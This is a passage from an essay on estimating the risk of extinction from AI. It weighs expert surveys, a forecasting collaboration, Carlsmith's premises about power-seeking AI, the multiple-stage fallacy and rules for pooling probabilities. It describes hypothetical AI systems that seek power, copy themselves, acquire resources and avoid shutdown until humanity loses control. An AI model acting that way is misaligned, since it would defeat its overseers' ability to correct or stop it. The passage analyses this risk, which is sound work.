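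Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky is overconfident. He would correct for this and then give substantial weight to Yudkowsky's whole view of the problem, rather than accept or reject his answers one at a time. Suppose a project is worth funding only if a few of Yudkowsky's central claims are true, and he thinks this 90% likely while everyone else says 10%. Ngo halves the 90% and gives the result 30% of the weight:

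0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

This doubles the estimated value of the project, which Ngo thinks is rarely enough to change a decision about funding AI safety work. Shah replied that deferring to Yudkowsky can make a far larger difference. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would have wiped out humanity matters in only one future out of 10,000, compared with half of them if the chance is 50%. Ngo objected to taking one of Yudkowsky's figures without the rest of his views, but neither Ngo nor Shah would adopt the figure as it stands.

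Ngo also worries that judging people by their past statements favours those who repeat the average opinion of their colleagues. Anyone who reports their own judgement, as Lewis recommends, will look more extreme and make more dramatic mistakes. That is a fair excuse for some bold forecasters, but less so for Yudkowsky, because he argues against adjusting as far toward other people's views as Lewis wants.

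### What AI researchers believe

People who don't want to rely on one expert can look at surveys of thousands. Katja Grace led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. About 68% of them thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

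The respondents answered the survey in October 2023, and AI has changed so much since then that they may now think differently. The answers also depended heavily on the wording. When the survey asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans failing to control AI, the median was 10%. That was higher than the median for AI causing such a disaster in any way, even though losing control is only one of those ways and so can't be more probable than all of them combined.

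The same survey contains an even larger inconsistency about timing. As a group, the researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but they didn't give an even chance of every occupation becoming fully automatable until 2116. These questions are similar enough that someone with a settled view of the future would be unlikely to give answers 69 years apart.

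Someone who defers to AI researchers should therefore take the risk of extinction seriously and reject Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but give little weight to the difference between 5% and 10%. The result is also relevant to Lewis's test for new arguments. By 2023, Yudkowsky had been publishing his case for many years. If it were as decisive as he thinks, far more of the experts who knew it should have come to agree with him.

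### Does it matter if sceptics haven't engaged?

People who believe the argument often reply that most AI researchers don't know it. One contributor to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* thinks many machine-learning researchers don't even consider literal extinction as a possible outcome. A researcher who has never thought about a question isn't much of an authority on it, even if they have published in the best journals.

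Trammell describes how doubters drop out of a debate before hearing every argument. He thinks their decision to leave is itself evidence, because they heard enough to judge whether the debate was worth more of their time and decided it wasn't. He concludes that even people who know the arguments well should often give a lot of weight to widespread disagreement from people who don't.

How much a person's leaving counts against a claim depends on why people leave. Suppose half of all listeners leave at once because the conclusion sounds like science fiction, whether or not it is true. The rest listen to the opening argument, and 40% of them leave if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. In total, 70% of listeners leave if the claim is true and 80% if it is false. One person leaving is only about 1.14 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so it is very weak evidence against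 the claim.

The people who stay are evidence too. In this example, 30% stay if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, so a listener is 1.5 times as likely to stay if it is true. If 75 out of 100 listeners leave, the evidence from those who leave and those who stay almost cancels out. Departures count against the claim only if more people leave than would have left if it were true. Trammell is right that not engaging can be evidence, but nobody knows how many people would disengage if the claims about AI risk were true, so it's hard to justify giving disengagement much weight here.

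People can also leave a discussion because of how someone presents an argument. Noosphere89 quotes a writer called 1a3orn, who compares this to advance-fee scams, in which an implausible opening message puts off everyone except the people most likely to pay. An unconvincing early step or an abrasive leader can drive away critics who might have refuted the later steps. In that case, neither the critics' departure nor the lack of refutations is good evidence about whether the claim is true.

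Trammell's account predicts that if people chosen at random had to hear all the arguments for a claim that survives only through this kind of filtering, most would remain unpersuaded.

### Eighty hours of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, came fairly close to running this test. In a study it published in 2024, which the organisers called an adversarial collaboration, 22 people who disagreed about AI spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions whose answers might change each other's minds. The concerned participants were specialists in relevant subjects, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Participants each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, with a median of 80 among the sceptics.

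At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, these figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

The sceptics' odds rose by a factor of about 1.2, and the concerned group's fell by a factor of about 1.3. These changes are not trivial, but a sceptic would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 330 to reach the concerned group's starting point. Levy (2026), in *When Should we Argue?*, suggests that political partisans do respond to arguments, but so slightly that other people seldom notice, and that this may be rational. Someone who already has a lot of evidence shouldn't change their mind much after one conversation. That explanation is less convincing for so little movement after 80 hours, unless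 the participants had already heard most of the arguments.

The study is good evidence against the idea that sceptics would agree with Yudkowsky if they took the time to understand him. It differs slightly from Trammell's test because the institute chose the sceptics for their scepticism instead of at random. Some of them had already debated AI risk in an earlier tournament without changing their minds, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. The result is also awkward for the sceptics, because the concerned group still gave an estimate of 20% after hearing the sceptics' best arguments.

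The two groups struggled to find future events that would bring their views closer together. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would discover, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. They were much closer on a broader range of outcomes over the next thousand years, which included major falls in population and very low wellbeing as well as extinction. The sceptics put the chance of such outcomes at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

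One difference was that the concerned participants were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics doubted were much use in forecasting. Weeks of discussion about AI couldn't resolve this, because each side judged the evidence by a different standard.

### Who is an expert on something that has never happened?

Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether explosives many thousands of times more powerful than existing ones would soon be built. Most experts on explosives would have said no, while the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. To choose between them, the person would have had to realise that the question was more about physics than about explosives, which already required some understanding of the answer.

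The groups that might count as experts on AI and extinction disagree just as sharply. Their questions differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable:

| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| Leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety, February 2026 (59 people) | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
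| Concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical participants | Existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 | 0.12% |

Each group's opinion deserves some weight. AI researchers know how to build these systems, but many have spent little time on what a system smarter than its makers would do. Specialists in existential risk have spent years on that question, but most of them probably chose the field because they already found the danger plausible. Lewis makes the same point about philosophers of religion, who are much more likely to believe in God than other philosophers. Superforecasters have proved their skill, but mostly on questions that were resolved within a few years.

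Lewis suggests looking at which side tends to persuade the other when the groups talk. If explosives experts who met the physicists had adopted the physicists' view, an outsider could have guessed who was right without learning any physics. For AI, it isn't clear which side is persuading the other. Karnofsky and some others were publicly fairly dismissive of the risk before they came to take it seriously. But the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration lowered their estimate, and people who become alarmed are more likely to announce it than people who gradually stop worrying.

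He also suggests that people use their own reasoning to divide a question into parts and then defer on each part. Some astronomers once thought space travel was impossible. They agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration it required but were wrong about whether a rocket could produce it, which an outsider should have asked the rocket scientists. Collman likewise finds other perspectives more useful on smaller parts of the AI problem. Someone considering the case for doom could ask AI researchers, for example, how training shapes a system's behaviour. This makes good use of what each group knows, but much of the disagreement is about the goals of a superintelligent machine, which no profession has studied by observing one.

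When no group is clearly more reliable than the others, Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer. This advice counts against Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and also against being sure of survival because the superforecasters are. Researchers have begun collecting predictions that could later show which groups forecast the effects of AI well over decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for example, experts gave roughly a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. Even if a group built a good record on such questions, people would still disagree about whether skill at forecasting politics carries over to forecasting extinction.

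## How much confidence a chain of reasoning can carry

When experts disagree this much, a reader may go back to the argument and estimate a probability from its steps. That estimate is only as reliable as the steps, so someone who concludes that extinction is 99% likely still has to allow for the chance that the argument contains a mistake.

### Inside and outside the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula while studying fears that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. If X is the catastrophe, then:

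P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

Physicists who write a safety report can estimate P(X | sound), the probability of catastrophe given that their reasoning is sound. They can't fully allow for errors in that reasoning, because doing so would take another argument, which could also contain errors.

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The reader should then estimate the risk at just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Even so, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical papers which implies that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if they all faced as much scrutiny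 as the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

Long arguments have more places to go wrong. One analysis of an accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory used about 30 steps to put the chance of a particular disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The accelerator had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in the safety case. The physicists had been reassured that natural particle collisions hadn't destroyed the Earth, but nobody would have been alive to observe it if they had. The researchers fixed the gap and found that the risk was still tiny, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

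Reasoning from a good theory can still lead to this kind of error. Lord Kelvin, who had confirmed his brother's prediction about ice, also used the physics of heat to estimate the Earth's age, and got 20 to 40 million years. He hadn't allowed for the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet.

Scott Alexander uses an election to make the same point in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. A statistical model might give the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, but a person's own confidence should be much lower, because programmers introduce serious bugs more often than once in a billion attempts. Similarly, someone who is 99% sure that an argument is sound can use it to reduce the probability of a claim by at most a factor of 100, however small a probability the argument gives.

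Most of these examples are about very small probabilities, but Ord and colleagues note that doubts about an argument bring very large ones down in the same way. Suppose the case for extinction implies a probability of 99% if it is sound, a reader thinks it is 80% likely to be sound, and the reader would otherwise put extinction at 10%:

0.99 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.792 + 0.020 = 81%

This reader would have to be about 90% sure that the whole argument is sound to keep an estimate above 90%, as MIRI's research leadership does if governments don't respond aggressively. Few people are that sure of a long argument about something nobody has observed.

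### What to believe if the argument fails

The 10% in that calculation didn't come from the argument, and couldn't have, since it is the probability of extinction if the argument is wrong. It makes a large difference:

| Chance that the argument is sound | Result if "otherwise" is 10% | Result if "otherwise" is 50% | Result if "otherwise" is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 89% | 97% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 95% |
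| 20% | 28% | 60% | 92% |

In the last column, a reader can reject the argument almost completely and still be over 90% confident in its conclusion. Ord and colleagues consider this the hardest figure in the formula to estimate.

Alexander suggests moving back towards the prior, the probability a person would have given without the argument. The election model was the only reason to move so far from 50%, so if it is unreliable, there is little reason to stay that far away. This holds even though a bug could have made the incumbent's chances look too low as easily as too high. For extinction, though, people disagree about the prior. Ngo would base it on many disciplines, most of which don't predict doom, while Soares considers ruin the default.

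The prior is also slightly too high an estimate of the probability of extinction if the argument fails. Finding that the best argument for extinction is wrong would be a reason to think extinction is slightly less likely than it seemed before anyone proposed the argument, because there is usually a sound argument for a true conclusion.

Alexander allows an exception for lotteries. If Bob is one of a billion people who each hold a ticket, his chance of winning is one in a billion. Doubts about how the lottery works don't raise it, since a crooked lottery is no more likely to favour Bob than anyone else. MIRI compares a good outcome from AI to a winning lottery ticket, and if that comparison is right, its conclusion is exempt from most of this correction. But Bob's chance is low because nobody is trying to make him win, whereas AI developers are trying to get the goals they want. The argument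 has to establish, among other things, whether their training methods make those goals much more likely.

A second, independent argument would help more. In a 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, physicists argued that any black hole would quickly evaporate. They added that one that didn't evaporate would probably keep its electric charge and so be harmless. Finally, they showed that if stable, neutral black holes could swallow the Earth quickly, such black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. Each argument covers the case in which the previous ones fail. If the case for extinction had two independent arguments, each 80% likely to be sound and each implying 99%, the chance that both fail would be only 4%, and the overall probability of extinction would rise from 81% to 95%. The arguments people usually offer share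 assumptions about how AI systems acquire goals, so the real gain would be smaller.

### Carlsmith's six premises

So far the 99% has been an assumption. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calculated a figure by giving a probability to every step of a similar argument. Joseph Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds work on AI risk. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans with a realistic understanding of what they could gain from power over people. He estimated each premise on the assumption that the ones before it were true:

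| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
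| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for each premise. Someone who now thinks the first two premises are certain, and agrees with him about the rest, would also get about 10%. The remaining optimism comes mostly from doubts about the third and fifth premises. He points out, for example, that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, is still far from the end of human control.

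He warns readers not to take the result too seriously. His low and high estimates for each premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also felt that the story was "a very specific way things could go", and that such stories are usually wrong. In addition, most of the people he discussed AI with were already worried about it, which could have made him worry too much. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities, so a reader who applies Ord's formula to his 5% may partly count them twice.

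Other people have assigned very different probabilities to the same kind of chain. A group of superforecasters who considered Carlsmith's premises put the overall risk at 1%. They gave the fifth premise a probability of 5%, where he had given 40%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure was much too low. He gave about 85% to the arrival of such systems by 2070, 95% to the difficulty of making them safe, and 95% to catastrophe if both were true. These multiply to about 77%. Carlsmith's own three-premise version has 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. Both multiplied three probabilities, so multiplication alone can't explain the gap between their estimates.

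### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky nevertheless thinks that estimates like Carlsmith's tend to be too low. He calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and Jeff Kaufman quotes his explanation in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination could fail. If Trump reached the last stage, he would already have won the earlier ones, showing that he was much stronger than people had thought. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver estimated the later stages using his original opinion of Trump.

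If it rains on ninety-nine of a hundred neighbouring houses, it will almost certainly rain on the last one too. Someone who multiplies a hundred separate forecasts makes this error, and can put the chance of rain on all the houses far too low.

Yudkowsky adds that people often forget other routes to the same outcome, and that they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. If six stages each have a 95% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance of all six is 74%. A cautious person who gives each stage 80% gets 26%. A sceptic can lower the total further by splitting the stages into smaller ones.

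Kaufman had a personal reason to reply, because Yudkowsky had called one of his estimates an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. The estimate was about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman had explained in a footnote that each probability was conditional on nothing having gone wrong earlier. He had also decided beforehand how high the overall probability would have to be for him to sign up. He could think of other routes to revival, but considered them too unlikely to matter.

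Kaufman accepts that it is hard to imagine several surprising events and fully adjust to them, but he still prefers estimating in stages to making a single guess. People predicting how many potential customers will buy something, for instance, do much better by estimating the loss at each step. However, they can usually measure those losses, while Carlsmith had no past cases of powerful AI systems to measure.

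Carlsmith knew about the fallacy before he published. He wrote the shorter version of his argument partly to check for it, though he doubted that this helped much because he had spent so long thinking in terms of six premises. He also called the product of his six probabilities a lower bound, since AI could cause a catastrophe in a way that doesn't satisfy all six premises. He would add a percentage point or two for this. In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one critic guessed that the fallacy explained much of their disagreement. Carlsmith replied that refusing to divide a claim into parts can hide how many things must be true for the claim to hold.

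These criticisms are good reasons to distrust a low product, but they don't show how much to raise it. Someone who thinks Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise is too low has to explain what would make recovery so unlikely after a trillion dollars of damage, which would be more useful than calling the estimate a fallacy.

### What has to go right

Soares thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, depends on a long list of conditions. There must be some way to use advanced AI that prevents disaster, and a leading developer must know of it and have time to carry it out. Researchers must foresee every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. The developer's managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and the technology must not leak to less careful people. On this view ruin is disjunctive, meaning that failure at any one of these points could be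 enough to cause it. Soares puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

When people are unsure about every condition in an argument, their estimate can depend on whether they list the conditions for catastrophe or for survival. Suppose there are four independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of holding. The probability of catastrophe is about 6% if catastrophe requires all four, but about 94% if survival requires all four, even though the person calculating it is equally uncertain about the conditions in both cases.

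*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly suggests that Carlsmith's framing lowers people's estimates because it is about avoiding a catastrophe. The reviewer would rather ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which would take more than getting to 2070 without one.

Soares expected to be accused of the opposite error, since he had warned others about multiplying the probabilities of stages and was now doing it for survival. He accepts that his conditions are correlated, mainly because the same human competence would help with all of them. If survival requires five independent conditions, each with an even chance of holding, its probability is about 3%. Now suppose humanity has an even chance of being competent, and each condition is 90% likely to hold if it is and 10% likely if it isn't. Each condition still has an even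 chance overall, but the probability of survival rises to about 30%.

As Soares says, listing more problems can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks this chance is small, and cites the American government's response to COVID-19. So his confidence depends much more on his judgement of how governments and companies will behave than on the length of his list. He also grants that a very good technical solution could make up for a badly run company, so some of his conditions aren't strictly necessary.

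*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how people can overestimate a disjunction for the same reason they underestimate a conjunction. If each of ten independent routes to disaster has a 1% chance, the total risk is just under 10%. Someone who is reluctant to go below 5% for any route, and so assigns 5% to each, gets about 40%.

A reader of Soares's argument raised a different objection, that showing many ways to fail within a model doesn't show that the model is right. Progress in AI might stall, regulation might cripple it, or safe AI might be easy to build. Another, more pessimistic reader put the chances of these at less than 5%, 10% and 10% respectively. If they are independent, the chance of at least one could still be as high as 23%. Ruin could be likely even then, but anyone who sees a more than 90% chance of ruin needs figures well below those limits.

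The probabilities of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%, so the framing wouldn't matter if people estimated everything correctly. Someone can therefore write out both lists, estimate them on different days and compare the totals. If the first list puts catastrophe at 5% and the second puts survival at 10%, at least one number is badly wrong. It is then useful to ask what would happen if particular conditions failed. For example, if a developer's technology leaked, would catastrophe follow, or would people have time to respond?

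### Hume and long arguments

Some critics think nobody should draw strong conclusions about the future from arguments like these, whichever outcome they support. One critic cites David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that people learn what causes what only from experience. We expect the sun to rise because it always has. Nobody has experience of a superintelligent machine, so on this view nobody can work out by reasoning alone what it would do. Hume also warned against connecting "too long a chain of consequences together", because something unforeseen always happens. The critic adds that no blacksmith in 1450 could have predicted the semiconductor, and concludes that people should be much less certain about AI and rely more on observing real systems.

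This seems right as a warning against 99% confidence. Chains of reasoning about society have a poor record, and each step in this one depends on what many people will do. But Hume's principle also applies to reassuring predictions. If experience can't show that a superintelligent machine would kill everyone, it can't show that people would live safely alongside one either. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because of something nobody had experienced, and the true age was far outside his range.

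Refusing to give a probability doesn't avoid the difficulty for long. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which engineers had warned against without large statistical trials to rely on. Probabilities in such cases are often rough and disputed, but people who can't avoid a choice have to use them. Carlsmith sympathises with people who distrust all forecasts about the distant future, but thinks our actions amount to a bet on it anyway.

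One reader of the Humean argument agreed that most people should be less certain, but pointed out that this also counts against very low estimates. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that future evidence will justify a 5% credence in doom should already have a credence of at least 0.5% (10% of 5%). The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study finished at 0.12%. To hold that estimate consistently, a person has to think there is at most about a 1 in 40 chance of ever having good reason to raise it to 5%.

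## How to combine differing probabilities

If one group puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and another puts it at 20%, taking the average is often sensible, but there are several ways to average probabilities, and they can give very different answers. Sometimes it is better to trust the best judge and ignore the rest. Whether to average or rely on one judge depends mostly on whether the judges tend to make the same mistakes and whether anyone can tell who the best judge is.

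### Can a crowd beat an expert?

Jack Soll of Duke University asks his students how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. According to the Fuqua School of Business's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, a single guess is wrong by $45 on average. The average of two guesses is typically wrong by $35, and the average of three by $30. The average of all the guesses is $70, and the right answer is $69.

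Guesses that are too high cancel guesses that are too low, but an error that everyone shares doesn't cancel. The formula for averaging one person's repeated guesses also applies to different people, though their errors usually have a lower correlation, *r*. If each judge's error variance (their average squared error) is *v*, the average of *n* judges has an error variance of:

*v* × (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

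Adding judges shrinks the part that depends on *n* but does nothing about *r* itself:

| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 10 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33*v* | 0.10*v* | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.47*v* | 0.28*v* | 0.20*v* |
| 0.6 | 0.73*v* | 0.64*v* | 0.60*v* |

An expert whose typical error is 30% smaller than everyone else's has 0.49 times their error variance, because 0.7 squared is 0.49. If the others' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the expert beats the average of any number of them. If the correlation is 0.2, the average of just three of them beats the expert.

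Even an expert who is more accurate than any crowd may benefit from a second opinion. If the expert's error variance is 0.49*v*, an ordinary judge's is *v*, and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has an error variance of (0.49*v* + *v*) ÷ 4, or about 0.37*v*, which is considerably lower than the expert's alone.

Where the opinions come from therefore matters more than how many there are. Specialists in existential risk have read many of the same essays, and superforecasters have learned similar habits. If each person's error had variance *v*, and errors had a correlation of 0.6 within each group but were independent between the groups, the average of one specialist and one superforecaster would have an error variance of 0.5*v*. The average of a hundred people from the same group would have an error variance of 0.604*v*.

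### People choose when they should average

The most accurate expert is useful only if you can identify them. In January 2006, the *Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of roughly 50 economists over the previous six months. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) report in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* that, for the first half of 2006, his forecast of economic growth ranked 34th and his inflation forecast ranked 32nd.

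People still often choose one estimate instead of averaging. In four experiments published in 2009, Soll and Richard Larrick studied how people revise an estimate after seeing someone else's. According to Bednarik and Schultze's summary in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (2015), people settled on one of the two estimates in close to half of the cases and averaged them in only about a fifth. In one study, they kept their own estimate 36.1% of the time, switched to the other person's 10.0% of the time, and ended up near the average 17.5% of the time.

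When two judges make independent errors, averaging their estimates beats choosing the better judge's unless the other's error variance is more than three times as large, which means a typical error more than about 1.7 times as large. This comparison assumes that nobody picks the wrong judge. Choosing looks better when the judges share a bias, because averaging can't remove it.

Bednarik and Schultze point out that people can also give more weight to the better judge without ignoring the other. This works better than averaging or choosing if they know exactly how accurate each judge is, and it still works fairly well if they misjudge accuracy. For example, if a person and an adviser both have error variance *v*, but the person believes their own is a third of the adviser's, they will give their own estimate 75% of the weight. The combined estimate will have an error variance of 0.625*v*, compared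 with 0.5*v* from averaging and *v* from ignoring the adviser.

People may choose a single forecast too often, instead of averaging several, because they misunderstand how averaging affects error. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about a committee whose five members forecast attendance at film screenings, with typical errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. When asked how large the error would be if someone averaged all five forecasts, 67 said 30. That would be right only if all five members always erred in the same direction.

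### Small groups of good judges

Mannes and colleagues tested a compromise, which was to rank the judges by past accuracy and average the best few. They used 40 sets of laboratory data, containing 31,700 estimates of things such as temperatures, distances and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. They then measured how much smaller each method's error was than the average judge's:

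| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Follow the best judge in the latest round | 12% | 15% |
| Follow the judge with the best overall record | 25% | 10% |
| Average the top few in the latest round | 34% | 26% |
| Average the top few by overall record | 42% | 24% |

The figures for the top few are averages over groups of two to ten. These groups clearly beat the single best judge on both kinds of data. Their advantage over the whole crowd was smaller and often small enough to be due to chance. However, the groups that the researchers picked by the economists' latest results did beat the whole crowd. *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), the published version of this research, covers 90 data sets and recommends groups of about five.

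In another of their experiments, 80 students earned money by choosing which of 11 economists to rely on over 24 rounds of interest-rate forecasts. Students who could pick only one economist or the average of all 11 picked a single economist 80% of the time. Students who could also pick a small group did so 59% of the time and picked a single economist 13% of the time. Even so, only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by averaging all 11 forecasts in every round.

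The advantage of averaging also holds for probabilities. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* compares individual forecasters with the group on 54 questions about disease outbreaks. Only six people beat the simple average of everyone's forecasts, and nobody beat a version of the average that the researchers had tuned.

But these results come from many questions, and on a single question, such as whether AI will cause extinction, people can beat the average by luck. Many individuals' estimates of the risk from AI may be better than the average estimate, but this is little help unless we can identify them.

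Confidence isn't a reliable way to identify the better judge. The Psychologist describes research on pairs of people, in which the more confident partner is usually the better guide. But when a question misleads most people, it is better to follow the less confident partner. For example, most people answer one question about Swiss cities with Bern, because it is the capital, when the right answer is Zurich.

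Larger groups can make this problem worse. If people answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 32% of the time in a group of five and about 7% of the time in a group of 51. Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute and her colleagues suggest that for such decisions, groups of about five to seven randomly chosen people are likely to do better than larger ones. Both sides in the dispute about superintelligence think the question misleads people, but they disagree about which people.

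### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) note in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* that the ordinary average of several people's probabilities, known as linear pooling, is generally better than the individual figures. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which they calculate by converting each of the *n* probabilities to odds, multiplying the odds together, and taking the *n*th root.

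Suppose four people give AI doom probabilities of 95%, 10%, 5% and 1%. Linear pooling gives 28%. The odds are 19, 1/9, 1/19 and 1/99, which multiply to 1/891. The fourth root of that is about 1/5.5, which is a probability of 15%. The two rules react very differently when one person becomes more confident:

| Credences | Linear pooling | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 10%, 5%, 1% | 28% | 15% |
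| 99.99%, 10%, 5%, 1% | 29% | 47% |
| 99.9999%, 10%, 5%, 1% | 29% | 73% |
| 95%, 10%, 5%, 0.01% | 28% | 5% |

Raising a probability from 95% to 99.99% adds only about five percentage points but multiplies the odds by more than 500. Under linear pooling, if the most confident of the four goes above 95%, the result rises by at most about one more percentage point. Under the geometric mean, they can raise it as far as they like by adding nines to their estimate, and a sceptic can lower it just as easily by adding zeros after the decimal point.

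However, linear pooling doesn't always limit the influence of a confident minority. If 99 people put the risk at 0.12% and one puts it at 99%, linear pooling gives 1.1%, about nine times the majority's estimate. The geometric mean gives 0.13%. It gives a lone believer much less influence when almost everyone else thinks something is very unlikely.

An extreme figure deserves extra influence if it comes from better information. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends linear pooling, but one reader simulated experts who had each watched the same uncertain process up to a different moment, and the geometric mean did better than linear pooling. This was because the experts who had watched longest knew most and tended to give the most extreme forecasts. The essay argues that extreme figures may also come from unreliable people, who can then move the geometric mean without limit. Someone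 who is 99.99% sure of doom could be exceptionally well informed or just overconfident, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

The geometric mean seems to have a small advantage in practice. On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, its average squared error was 0.130, compared with 0.138 for linear pooling. Giving more weight to recent forecasts reduced these errors to 0.116 and 0.122, so the weights mattered more than the choice of rule. These questions had known answers, though, and on many of them forecasters could react to fresh news.

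### What each rule preserves

Linear pooling keeps probabilities consistent with each other. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. Linear pooling gives every outcome one-third. The geometric mean of the odds gives each 32.5%, which adds up to only about 97%. We can scale the figures up to total 100%, but then the probability of one outcome, such as extinction, could change depending on whether the other two are considered separately or together.

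The geometric mean of the odds gives the same answer whether people pool their opinions before or after seeing new evidence. Suppose two experts give a claim 50% and 10%, and then both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises their probabilities to 90% and 50%. Pooling the original probabilities this way gives 25%, which the evidence raises to 75%, and pooling the updated probabilities also gives 75%. Linear pooling, which averages the probabilities, gives 30% at first, which the evidence raises to 79%, but averaging the updated probabilities gives 70%.

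A defender of linear pooling can reply that the evidence should also change each expert's weight. Suppose the evidence has a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The first expert gave it a 50% chance of appearing, and the second gave it 18%. If their weights change in proportion to those probabilities, as they would if the experts were betting against each other, the linear pool after the evidence is also 79%.

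Neither linear pooling nor the geometric mean handles chains of reasoning consistently. Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates for the three premises of Carlsmith's shorter argument multiply to about 5% and 77%. Linear pooling of those totals gives 41%, but pooling the estimates for each premise and then multiplying the results gives 28%. With the geometric mean, pooling the totals gives 28%, while pooling the premises first gives 40%.

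Which rule is right depends on where the opinions came from. Linear pooling is right if one expert has used all the available information well, the others add nothing, and nobody knows which expert it is. The geometric mean is more suitable if everyone has roughly the same evidence and reads it with some random error in their log odds. The four figures in the example could have arisen in either way. This is why people who share Ngo's view of a group's credence as a summary that loses information deny that any rule has special status, and would rather know why one person says 95% and another says 1%.

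That seems right about the theory, but people who have to plan may still need a number. They can at least choose a pooling rule before seeing its result. Otherwise, someone pooling Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates could pick the rule that gives 28% or the one that gives 41%, whichever suited them.

### When agreement should make people more confident

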